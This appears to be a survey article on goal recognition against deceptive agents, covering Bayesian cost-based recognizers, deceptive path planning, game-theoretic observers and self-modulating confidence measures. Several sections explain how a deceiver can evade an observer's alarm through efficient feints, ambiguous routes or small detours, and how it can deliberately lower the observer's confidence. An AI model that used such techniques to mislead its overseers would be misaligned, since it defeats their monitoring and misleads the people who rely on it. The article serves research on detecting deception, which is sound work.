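# Goal recognition against deceptive agents: how observers and deceivers reason about each other

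## How observers infer goals and how agents mislead them

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. The agent, or actor, has one goal from a known list of candidates. The observer sees some or all of the actor's actions and judges which candidate is most likely, preferably before the actor reaches its goal. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1980s, often under the name of plan recognition, and its uses include smart homes, airport surveillance and the defence of computer networks. Most of this work assumes that the actor is not trying to deceive anyone. An actor with a reason to hide its goal may choose actions that mislead the observer, which makes those actions less reliable as evidence than they appear.

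### Ignoring, helping or hindering the observer

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) adopts Cohen, Perrault and Allen's distinction between keyhole and intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the actor behaves as it would if nobody were watching. In intended recognition, it chooses actions to make its goal clear, as when a driver moves early towards the exit lane. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) adds deceptive or adversarial recognition, where the actor deliberately misleads the observer or obscures what it is doing.

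The keyhole assumption is sometimes safe, as in the example *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives of a high-altitude drone monitoring targets on the ground. It is not safe when the actor is a burglar who has noticed the camera. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, were early in dropping the assumption that the actor does not resist being understood. Their actor is a hacker who hides some actions, and their observer infers the hidden actions from their effects. If the hacker gains full control of a machine, the observer infers the scan and break-in that must have come first, even if nobody saw them. If the event logs disappear, the observer infers that somebody deleted them. This method does not help when an actor misleads the observer through actions that are all in full view, because there are no hidden actions to infer.

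### From Bayes' rule to the cost of a detour

Older recognizers compared what they saw with a library of ready-made plans, which somebody had to write. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), did without the library. They used a planner, a program that finds a cheap sequence of actions leading to a given goal, and they started from Bayes' rule:

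P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here G is a candidate goal, O is the sequence of observed actions, P(G) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen anything, and α is whatever constant makes the results add up to 1. The hard part is P(O | G), the probability of seeing these actions from an actor that wants G. Ramírez and Geffner tied it to cost. Write c(G, O) for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and contains the observed actions in their order, and c(G, not O) for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without complying with them. Then they set

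P(O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(not O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, not O))

An actor with goal G either complies with O or does not, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one by the other removes α′, and what remains is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ)), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

With equal priors, Bayes' rule then makes the goal with the smallest Δ the most probable. The rate parameter β, a positive constant, sets how strictly the observer expects the actor to act efficiently. When β is close to zero, the observed actions have almost no effect on the probabilities. When β is high, even a small detour makes a goal look very unlikely.

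The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that an actor prefers plans that are closer to optimal, which is plausible enough. The second is that a single optimal plan can stand for all the plans that lead to a goal, which Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge is an approximation. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula treats compliance with the observations as being as likely as non-compliance, though counting the plans would put the probability of compliance at one in four.

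Their earlier method kept only goals that the actor could be pursuing optimally, whereas the new one tolerates inefficient behaviour. In one of their examples, an actor crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals, A to F, on a path that is not the shortest for any of them. The earlier method would have ruled out all six, but the new one ranks them. After six moves, the shortest route to A that follows the observed path is about 3.2 units longer than the shortest route that departs from it. For C the difference is only about 0.8 units, so C ranks above A. By the eleventh step, E, the true goal, is the only one that stands out.

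They also tested the method in six domains. When it was given half of the actor's actions and used a planner that finds optimal plans, it placed the true goal among the top-ranked goals in every problem. In one of the domains, network intrusion, the simulated hacker followed an optimal plan and did not try to disguise it.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, simplified the calculation by comparing c(G, O) with the cost of the cheapest plan for G, rather than the cheapest plan that avoids the observations. This works because, if the observed actions are wasteful for G, no cheapest plan for G contains them, so the cheapest plan already avoids them. The two versions give different results only when every cheapest plan for G includes the observations. From here on, "cost difference" means the extra cost of reaching a goal by way of the observed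 actions, compared with the cheapest plan for that goal.

Many authors simplify the probability as well, and let it fall exponentially with the cost difference:

P(G | O) = α · P(G) · exp(−β · cost difference)

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) model the observer this way in *Deceptive robot motion*, with β equal to 1. Each unit of waste then multiplies a goal's odds against another goal by exp(−β).

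### A grid with two goals

An actor starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid five columns wide and four rows high. It moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways, and each move has a cost of 1. The candidate goals are the top left and top right corners, each five moves from the start. The observer considers them equally likely, and β is 0.5. The actor's real goal is the top right corner, and it goes there without trying to deceive the observer.

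| Step | Move | Cost difference, left goal | Cost difference, right goal | Probability of right goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | up | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | right | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 5 | up (arrives) | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |

Steps upward bring the agent equally close to both goals, so they don't help the observer tell the goals apart. A step to the right adds two steps to the path to the goal on the left, one for the step itself and one for undoing it, which multiplies the odds on the goal on the right by e, about 2.7. Ramírez and Geffner's original formula gives 0.65 and 0.81 where the table has 0.73 and 0.88. The ranking is the same, although their formula gives some odd results when the agent's behaviour is inefficient for every goal.

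Masters and Sardina prove that, in navigation, the ranking of an actor's possible goals depends only on where the actor started and where it is now. The cost of the path already taken enters the cost difference for every goal equally, so it cancels. Airport staff trying to infer a passenger's destination therefore need to know the passenger's entrance and current position, but not any detour to the coffee stand. They can also calculate the probabilities for every spot in the building in advance, as a heat map. In the small grid, the probability of the right-hand goal is 0.12 anywhere in the leftmost column, and 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 in the successive columns to its right.

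An actor can draw the same map.

### Planning against the map

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses goal recognition to plan paths that mislead an observer. In its example, a convoy escorts a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy's planner takes the map, the start, the real goal, the other candidates and a model of the observer, and looks for a route that keeps the observer from identifying the real goal for as long as possible. A step is truthful if the model of the observer makes the real goal strictly more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise.

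Masters and Sardina adopted the military theorists Bell and Whaley's idea that there are two basic ways to deceive, either by showing the false or by hiding the true. In path planning, an actor shows the false by moving towards a decoy, a candidate goal it does not want. This is exaggeration, which Masters and Sardina call simulation. An actor hides the true by moving so that several goals stay equally plausible, which is ambiguity, or dissimulation. They measure exaggeration at each step by how far the probability of the leading decoy exceeds that of the real goal, and ambiguity by the entropy of the observer's beliefs, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the candidates.

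In the simplest exaggeration in the grid, the actor still wants the right-hand corner but first goes all the way to the left one.

| Step | Move | Cost difference, left goal | Cost difference, right goal | Probability of right goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | up | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 4 | up | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | up (at the decoy) | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |
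| 6 | right | 2 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 7 | right | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | right | 6 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 9 | right (arrives) | 8 | 4 | 0.88 |

At step 7, in the middle of the top row, the real goal is as probable as the left corner but not yet more probable. This is the last deceptive point, the last step at which some other goal is at least as probable as the real one. After it, the real goal is the most probable. A person would probably recognize the real goal sooner, since an actor that wanted the left corner would have stopped there at step 5. Masters and Sardina raise this objection to their own strategy. The automated recognizer still rates the left corner as more probable at step 6 because the route already taken cancels out of its calculation.

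The last deceptive point cannot come arbitrarily close to the goal. Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, b from the start to the decoy, and c from one goal to the other. Somewhere on the cheapest route between the goals, at a distance r from the real one, the two cost differences are equal:

r − a = (c − r) − b, and therefore r = (c + a − b) / 2

Within distance r of the real goal, every step is truthful, whatever path the actor took to get there. With several decoys, the smallest r applies. In the grid, r = (4 + 5 − 5) / 2 = 2, and the last deceptive point in the table is two moves from the corner. This is also why Masters and Sardina measure the reach of a deception by how much of the necessary journey the actor has completed at that point, here three moves out of five. They ignore the number of steps taken, since circling a decoy prolongs the deception without extending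 its reach.

An ambiguous path can have the same last deceptive point as the exaggerated path but take fewer moves. If the actor goes straight up the middle column and then turns right, the probability of the real goal is 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 at successive steps. The whole path takes five moves, the same as the honest path, while the exaggerated path takes nine. The drawback is that ambiguity misleads the observer less, because an undecided observer may guess right, while one who trusts the exaggerated path sends the assassin to the wrong corner.

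The pattern also holds on grids from real games, though less neatly. Masters and Sardina ran 50 route-finding problems on game maps, with three extra candidate goals placed at random. The optimal honest routes had an average path cost of 215.9. Going to a decoy first raised the average to 375.2 and kept the recognizer deceived at every point they tested before the radius. Heading straight for the best last deceptive point averaged only 245.2, but the routes included some truthful steps, and at some test points barely 60 per cent of the paths were deceptive. A version that avoided every truthful step on the way there was deceptive at every test point and averaged 248.7. By this standard, complete deception added about 15 per cent to the path cost of the honest routes. This version took some 700 times as long to compute as the plain version because the program calculated the probabilities as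 it went, but a heat map prepared beforehand would close most of that gap. Even the honest routes, which were not meant to mislead the observer, were deceptive at the halfway mark in 40 per cent of the problems.

Dragan and colleagues developed a similar account in robotics. Their robot reaches for one of two bottles, and they treat deception as an optimisation over the whole motion. To exaggerate, the robot picks the trajectory that maximises the decoy's probability, summed over time. To be ambiguous, it minimises the gap between the two bottles' probabilities. They add a switching strategy, which alternates between suggesting one bottle and the other. In their model, exaggeration keeps the real goal's probability lowest during the motion, and people watching the robot for the first time were most often wrong about the exaggerated motion.

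### The naive observer

All these planners assume that the deceiver knows the rule by which the observer infers goals, and that the observer does not expect deception. The deceiver needs the rule to compute the beliefs it wants to distort. The observer interprets each step as part of an attempt to reach a goal efficiently. Masters and Sardina call such an observer naive and acknowledge that their work depends on it. They think the assumption is reasonable for a single or first encounter, but expect an observer who meets the same deceiver several times to adapt. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) similarly criticizes the recognizers that deceptive planners adopt as observer models, because their designers typically built them for single episodes.

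That seems right, but an observer may not be naive even in a first encounter. The assassin's controller in the convoy story has good reason to suspect a feint the first time. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note that a deceiver may face an observer who is naive, aware of the deception, or somewhere in between, and that an aware observer has its own model of deception. A plan that is optimal against one observer may not be optimal against another. A strategic observer takes into account that the actor may choose its behaviour to mislead, and we need some terms from game theory to reason about such an observer.

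### Four terms from game theory

A player's type is its private information, which here is usually the actor's real goal. The grid has a left type and a right type. The actor is only one of these at a time, but a description of its strategy has to cover both, because the observer infers the goal by comparing what each would do. Suppose the left type always opens with a step to the left, and the right type does so half the time, as a feint. An observer who knows this and sees a step to the left should give the right goal a probability of one third, where the naive formula gives 0.27. If the right type always feints, the probability is one half, and the step carries no information about the goal. The observer still uses Bayes' rule, but the likelihood now comes from each type's strategy rather than from cost alone.

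A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. Exaggeration is the best response to a naive observer for an actor who wants the real goal to look improbable and doesn't mind taking a longer path. But if the actor always exaggerates and there are only two goals, the observer's best response is to guess the goal the actor is not heading toward. The actor's best response is then to walk straight to the real goal.

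A mixed strategy, which chooses at random with set probabilities, ends the circular reasoning. Dragan and colleagues describe a small game in which the robot conveys either its actual goal or a decoy, and the human either trusts or distrusts the motion. The human gains 1 for inferring the actual goal and loses 1 otherwise. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the robot is truthful with probability q, the human's average score is 2q − 1 for trusting it and 1 − 2q for distrusting it. Unless q is one half, one of these is positive and the human can exploit the robot's habit, so the robot should convey the actual goal and the decoy with equal probability.

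An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In the robot's game, the only equilibrium has both sides choosing evenly at random, so the human is right half the time, no better than without watching. The game leaves out the extra time and effort that detours take, which in practice limit how often an actor can mislead. When types are hidden and the observer sees moves before it acts, theorists mostly use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Each player acts optimally given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply to a move that no type would ever make, so theorists can disagree about what the observer should believe after seeing one.

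These terms do not tell an observer what to do in practice once it expects the actor to mislead it. Treating every move as evidence against the goal it suggests works only until the actor notices. Ignoring the actor's movements altogether protects the observer from manipulation, but it discards good evidence whenever the actor was honest or lacked the resources for a detour. A full equilibrium analysis requires the observer to know what the actor wants, what it can do and what it believes about being watched.

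## Lowering confidence when behaviour fits no goal

An observer can do without most of this knowledge if it mainly needs to avoid being confident in a wrong answer. It can use an ordinary recognizer, adjusted to be less confident as the actor's behaviour gets harder to explain. Masters and Sardina developed this approach in a 2019 paper on rational and irrational agents and extended it in a 2021 journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*. They do not model the deceiver. An actor may waste effort because it is lying, because it is drunk, or because its costs differ from those the observer assumes. They argue that in each case the recognizer should move towards rating all the goals as equally probable.

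Masters and Sardina show that two leading cost-based recognizers do not lower their confidence when behaviour fits no goal, even though a detour increases a goal's cost difference.

### Waste that counts against every goal

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) points out that AI research has no unified definition of rationality. Masters and Sardina use the word for sensitivity to cost, so the lowest-cost plan for a goal is fully rational. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't apply that definition directly. In their example, a cook may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted work for eggs or soup, but it is no sign of irrationality because the cook may want potatoes. Heating the oven, however, is useless for all three dishes. A cook who gets out the frying pan, peels potatoes and then opens a can of soup has also done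 unnecessary work, whichever dish is the goal.

Two sequences of observations can be compared for rationality without knowing the real goal. One is *strictly less rational* than the other if, for every candidate goal, the lowest-cost plan that includes the first sequence has a higher cost than the lowest-cost plan that includes the second. It is *uniformly less rational* if the extra cost is also the same for every goal. Walking in a circle back to the same spot is uniformly less rational than standing still, because it adds the length of the circle to the journey whatever the destination. A zigzag can have the same effect if it makes equal progress towards all the goals.

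Behaviour that is equally wasteful for every goal does not favour any of them. It gives an observer no reason to become more confident in the leading goal, and some reason to become less confident.

### Why the older formulas go wrong

In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, a goal's score before normalisation is 1 / (1 + a), where a = exp(β · Δ) and Δ is the goal's cost difference. If the score were 1 / a, waste that raised every Δ equally would multiply every a by the same factor, which would cancel in normalisation. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents this by lowering each score below 1 / a by a fraction 1 / (1 + a). This fraction is a half for a goal with no cost difference and almost zero for a goal with a large one, so the extra 1 lowers the leading goal's score most. As waste accumulates, a grows for every goal and the reductions shrink towards zero, so the leading goal gains the most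 probability after normalisation.

For example, in the grid with two goals and β at 0.5, the right-hand goal has a probability of 0.65 after the actor takes one step to the right. If the actor then steps back and returns, the probability rises to 0.69, and if it does so again, to 0.72. With endless pacing, it would approach 0.73. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's probability rises in this way whenever observations become uniformly less rational, even if only slightly.

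The second formula comes from a 2016 paper by Vered, Kaminka and Biham on recognising the goals of moving agents. It uses a ratio in place of a difference:

P(G | O) = α · c(G) / c(G, O)

Here c(G) is the lowest cost of any plan for G, and c(G, O) is again the lowest cost of a plan for G that includes the observed actions. The ratio is 1 if the actor has wasted nothing on the way to G and falls as the waste grows. Vered and her colleagues chose it because it had matched human judgements better than two alternatives.

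Suppose that a shop is five moves from the start and a station is ten, and that an actor sets off on a shortest path to the shop. Reaching the station would now take 14 moves in total. The ratios are 5/5 for the shop and 10/14 for the station, which gives the shop a probability of 0.58. If the actor then wastes four moves, the ratios become 5/9 and 10/18, and the two goals are equally probable. After 20 wasted moves, the station's probability is 0.60. With enough waste, the denominators become nearly equal, so each goal's probability approaches its share of the total distance from the start. The goal farthest from the start then has the highest probability, wherever the actor is.

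Both formulas were designed for a more or less rational actor, as Masters and Sardina acknowledge. But both use inefficiency to tell the goals apart, so the results they give on inefficient paths matter even when the actor isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### The rationality measure

Although the ratio is a poor guide to which goal is likely, its highest value shows how well any goal explains the actor's behaviour. Masters and Sardina call this the rationality measure:

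RM = the maximum, over all candidate goals G, of c(G) / c(G, O)

The measure is 1 as long as the actor's behaviour is optimal for at least one goal. It falls below 1 only when the behaviour is wasteful for all of them. Masters and Sardina put it into a formula that adjusts its own confidence:

P(G | O) = α · exp(−β · cost difference), with β = RM^γ

Apart from β, this is the simplified exponential formula with equal priors. The cost difference still determines the order of the goals, and β controls how far apart their probabilities are. Previously, a developer had to choose β in advance, but here it starts at 1 and falls as the actor wastes effort. The positive constant γ sets how quickly it falls. If the best ratio is 0.7, β is 0.7 when γ is 1 and 0.49 when γ is 2. Dropping the extra 1 from the denominator removes the first anomaly, and lowering β makes the probabilities more even.

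Masters and Sardina compared the formulas on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. In one case, an actor takes an optimal path towards the first goal, then repeatedly loops back to the same cell. The table gives the first goal's probability on successive visits to that cell, with γ set to 2.

| Visit | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 1 | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 0.1 | Self-modulating formula | Its β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
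| 1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

By the tenth visit, the self-modulating formula rates the three goals as almost equally likely, while the older formula's confidence is at least as high as at the start. Setting a low β in advance does not solve the problem, because it lowers the older formula's confidence on the first visit, when the actor has done nothing odd, and the probability still rises as the loops continue.

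In the other case, the actor zigzags between the goals. Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with β at 1, gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 and then, about six steps later, gives the first goal more than 0.99. The self-modulating formula gives the same two goals 0.63 and 0.60 at those points. At the end of the path, the probabilities of the most and least likely goals differ by 0.07 under the self-modulating formula and by 0.59 under Ramírez and Geffner's.

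Masters and Sardina also state a general result that their own tables contradict, namely that the gap in probability between any two goals narrows whenever behaviour becomes strictly less rational. At one stage of the zigzag, the gap between the first two goals grows from 0.04 to 0.33, because a few purposeful steps towards the first goal increase its lead faster than β falls. Even on the looping path, the gap between the two trailing goals widens from 0.02 to 0.16 after the first loop. A weaker result does hold. When behaviour becomes uniformly less rational, the odds between any two goals move closer to even, and the leading goal becomes less probable.

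Earlier work on airports showed that an actor's starting point and current position are enough to rank its possible goals. The journal version adds that, in navigation, they are also enough to reproduce the probabilities exactly for a given β, provided the extra 1 in the denominator is left out. The rationality measure, however, depends on how far the actor has walked, so a guard who makes a single spot check can tell which gate is most likely but not whether the passenger has been wandering.

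Confidence also cannot recover during an encounter, even if the actor walks purposefully from then on, because wasted steps stay in the cost of the path. Masters and Sardina leave this problem to future work.

Roboticists had already found one way to deal with this problem. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a robot's confidence in its model of a person. The paper's quadcopter models a walker as heading straight for a known target. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these by Bayes' rule as the walker moves. When the walker swerves to avoid a coffee spill that is missing from the model, the low values become more probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the quadcopter stays further away. Older observations gradually lose weight, so confidence can return once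 the walker is predictable again. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) extends this to several possible goals, inferring the goal and β together and allowing both to change over time.

A robot that only has to avoid a collision can respond to low confidence by keeping its distance. The delay before confidence falls still matters, and *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) gives a way to calculate how long a predictor takes to detect that its model does not explain the person's behaviour. But Fisac and colleagues assume that the walker does not react to the robot, which rules out deception.

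### An efficient feint

A deceiver does not have to behave erratically. The rationality measure takes the best ratio over all the goals, and an actor on an optimal path to a decoy has a ratio of 1 for that decoy. The results below are for the actor in the two-goal grid that wants the right-hand corner but visits the left one first, with γ at 2. The fixed version uses the same exponential formula but keeps β at 1.

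| Step | Move | Rationality measure | β | Probability of right goal, β fixed at 1 | Probability of right goal, self-modulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | up | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | left | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | up | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | up (at the decoy) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | right | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 7 | right | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
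| 8 | right | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 9 | right (arrives) | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

For the first five steps, the two versions are identical. The self-modulating formula gives the decoy a probability of 0.98, as it would for an honest actor. A different value of γ would not help, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. The measure falls only when the actor leaves the decoy, and by then the formula is lowering confidence in an answer that is about to become correct. If the observer sends its only guard to a corner once that corner's probability passes 0.9, the guard goes to the wrong corner at step 3. The right-hand corner never reaches 0.9, even when the actor is standing in it.

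The same thing happens in Masters and Sardina's own example. When the looping actor first reaches the cell where it will start to loop, its path has been optimal for the first goal. The measure is 1 and the first goal has a probability of 0.98, whichever goal the actor really wants.

An ambiguous actor can avoid suspicion altogether. The route up the middle column is a shortest path to its real goal, so the measure stays at 1 throughout.

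Like the older recognizer, the self-modulating formula still ranks the left corner first at step 6, after the actor has walked away from it. Masters and Sardina prove that self-modulation never changes the order in which Ramírez and Geffner's formula ranks the goals. They present this as a strength because the new formula keeps the logic of the old one, but it also means that whenever the old formula ranks the wrong goal first, the new one does too.

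Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, similarly argue that the method is good for irrational behaviour but not necessarily for deception, because lowering β evens out the goals' probabilities and cannot raise that of the real goal in particular. They added the measure to a recognizer that also used the actor's eye movements, but it did not improve performance.

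Inferring β by Bayes' rule, as the roboticists do, would not remove the problem either, because an actor heading straight for a decoy provides good evidence for a high β. An honest actor bound for the left corner could make the same first five moves. To tell the two apart at that stage, an observer already needs a model of the deceiver, in the form of an estimate of how often an actor that wants the right corner would begin this way.

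### What an alarm is worth

Masters and Sardina say the self-modulating formula helps an observer avoid unwarranted conclusions, avoid swinging between incompatible decisions, and flag possible deception when confidence drops below a set level. They do not claim that it finds a deceiver's real goal. The zigzag path supports the first two benefits. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β at 1, an observer who acts when any goal's probability passes 0.9 would act three times, on the first goal, then the third, then the first again. Under the self-modulating formula, the same observer would act once, at the beginning, when the actor was still on an optimal path.

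The value of the third benefit depends on how much waste a deceiver needs. If an alarm goes off when the measure drops below 0.8, an actor can take a route up to a quarter longer than the shortest one without triggering it. In the small grid, a visit to the decoy would trigger the alarm, because even the shortest detour adds two moves to five. Larger maps give the actor more room. In Masters and Sardina's experiments on game maps, going to a decoy first lowered the average ratio for the real goal to about 0.58, which the alarm would usually catch. But routes that avoided every truthful step until the last deceptive point were only about 15 per cent longer than the honest route, giving a ratio of about 0.87. An alarm strict enough to catch those would also go off for many passengers who had only stopped for coffee.

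Masters, Gallagher and colleagues accept in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026) that when behaviour is not rational, goal recognition can flag the problem but not solve it, so somebody has to respond to the alarm. In their study, 30 people watched videos of robots and delivery vehicles, some heading for a dangerous goal, and pressed a button when they became suspicious. Some agents loitered near the dangerous goal, some kept their goal ambiguous, and others made repeated detours to random places to deceive observers. People flagged 85 to 88 per cent of each of these three kinds, compared with 23 per cent of the agents that went efficiently to a safe goal.

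People flagged the deceptive and ambiguous agents when they were closer to a dangerous goal, on average 11.6 and 11.3 steps from the nearest one, compared with 14.6 for the loiterers. Loiterers also held people's attention longest. People let about eight actions pass between flagging a loiterer and stopping it, compared with four for the deceptive agents and between two and three for the ambiguous ones. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could exploit this by using a loiterer to distract the observer from a second agent. People also flagged 92 per cent of the agents that went straight to a dangerous goal, whose rationality measure would have been 1. They had been told which goals were dangerous, which the measure does not take into account.

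A deceiver who knows about the self-modulating formula can also lower the observer's confidence on purpose. In the grid, if an actor paces back and forth twice before walking honestly to the right-hand corner, which adds four moves, the observer's confidence in that corner is 0.77 on arrival instead of 0.98. Liu and colleagues build a comparable preference into a deceptive agent, which weighs its expected reward against a measure of irrationality similar to Masters and Sardina's. The measure Liu and colleagues use is high when the agent's actions make little progress towards any goal. Such an agent might well set off the alarm, but the observer would then have little idea which goal to protect.

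An observer with extremely low confidence learns nothing by watching. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, plan deceptive routes against observers who expect different degrees of efficiency. An observer who expects no efficiency at all has no reason to prefer one goal to another, whatever the actor does. The actor can't mislead this observer, so it takes the shortest path to its real goal, and the observer still can't tell which goal that is.

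Without some memory of earlier encounters, the self-modulating formula would give the tenth efficient feint the same perfect score as the first. Masters and Sardina suggest that an observer could catch such a feint the second time by remembering the actor's rationality measure and using it to predict how wasteful the actor will be in future. The feint in the grid ends with a measure of 0.56, which gives a β of 0.31. If the observer began the next encounter with that β, the right-hand corner would have a probability of 0.23 rather than 0.02 when the actor reached the decoy, though the left corner would still be the clear favourite.

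## Modelling human limits and reading signals that are hard to fake

Lowering β treats all inefficient behaviour the same way, whatever its cause. But an observer who knows why an actor departs from the most efficient plan can often learn something about its goal from the detour. Some researchers have therefore modelled the causes of inefficiency. Others have looked for evidence that a deceiver finds harder to control than its route, such as eye movements.

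### Actors that plan only part of the way

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor that cannot plan all the way to its goal. One test domain is a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors and single-use keys. In one example, an actor that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and so puts the gem out of reach. No plan that reaches the blue gem contains these actions, so a cost-based recognizer gives the true goal an infinite cost and a probability of zero.

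The modelled actor draws a random search budget, the number of states it may explore before it has to move. It then searches for a route, usually but not always exploring the most promising state next. The probability of exploring a state s next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ). Here f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus an estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and γ (a different quantity from Masters and Sardina's γ) sets how erratic the search is. When the budget runs out, the actor carries out the partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan ends or when something unexpected happens.

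The recognizer uses this model to infer the actor's goal from its actions. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict what the actor does next. It extends a plan only once the actor has gone beyond it, which saves a great deal of computation.

Tan and colleagues compared their method with an older one that assumes the actor knows the best way to its goal but makes random slips. Eight people watched ten maze runs, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the actor wanted. Their judgements correlated more strongly with the new method's (0.89) than with the older method's (0.51). In one run, the older method kept favouring the yellow gem after the actor had turned back for another key, because it treated turning back as a plausible slip.

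In another test, real people played the maze, and the new method ranked their true goal first 79 per cent of the time after seeing three quarters of their actions. In a puzzle about building words from lettered blocks, the figure was 73 per cent. However, the results depend on modelling the actor's limits correctly. When simulated actors in the word puzzle estimated their distance from the goal more crudely than the recognizer assumed, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent.

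None of these actors was trying to mislead anyone. Against the feint in the two-goal grid, the method would probably do as badly as the others at first. It should recover sooner, though, because a plan to reach the left corner ends there, so the first step away would be strong evidence against that goal. This helps only if the observer has not yet committed its guard.

### Learning an actor's habits

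A recognizer can also learn how an actor behaves without knowing why. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or an office to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, a recognizer that assumes efficient behaviour rates the store and the office as equally likely, while one that has learned the habit rates the office as more likely.

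GRAIL trains one model for each candidate goal on recordings of actors pursuing that goal. Each model predicts the action an actor would take in a given situation. GRAIL then picks the goal whose model's predictions have the smallest average squared difference from the observed actions. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the models. In the simplest, behavioural cloning, the model learns directly to predict the recorded actions. In the other two, GAIL and AIRL, a second program learns to distinguish the model's behaviour from the recordings, and the model learns to make this harder.

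They first tested a version of the park example on a small grid with two goals. After seeing 20 to 40 per cent of the path, all three versions identified the goal perfectly. GRAQL, a recognizer that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error, did about as well as guessing. In a further test, the actors made needless half-turns before every action. The table gives F1-scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for the six-goal version of this test, with actors that took the shortest path.

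| Behaviour | Share of path seen | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

AIRL scored slightly below GAIL throughout. When the actor took shortest paths, GRAQL beat behavioural cloning in all nine combinations of goals and visibility that Elhadad and colleagues tried, so learning from a few recordings is a disadvantage when the actor is efficient.

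These results show that an observer who treats a consistent habit as noise loses useful evidence. We can conclude less from them about deception, because Elhadad and colleagues designed the habits themselves and tested GRAIL on the same kind of behaviour it had learned from. To learn a deceiver's habits, an observer would need recordings labelled with the deceiver's true goals. GRAIL could then learn a feint like any other habit, for example that this actor starts left when it wants the right-hand corner. If the recordings show only honest actors, a deceiver who copies the usual route to the decoy will perfectly match GRAIL's model of the decoy goal.

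An observer can rarely tell from a single route why the actor took it. The actor in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* follows the lowest-cost path on a private map, which looks wasteful to an observer who doesn't have the map. A deceiver could take the same path. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that methods for modelling an opponent often need some prior knowledge of the opponent, and a deceiver has good reason to supply false information.

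### What observers notice and remember

Observers have limits too. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) aim to predict which goal a human observer will believe an agent is pursuing, whether or not that belief is correct. They intend the model mainly for planning deception, but it also shows where an observer is vulnerable.

They start with confirmation bias. Their observer uses its previous beliefs as the starting point for each new judgement:

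P(G now) = α · exp(−β · cost difference) · P(G one step earlier)

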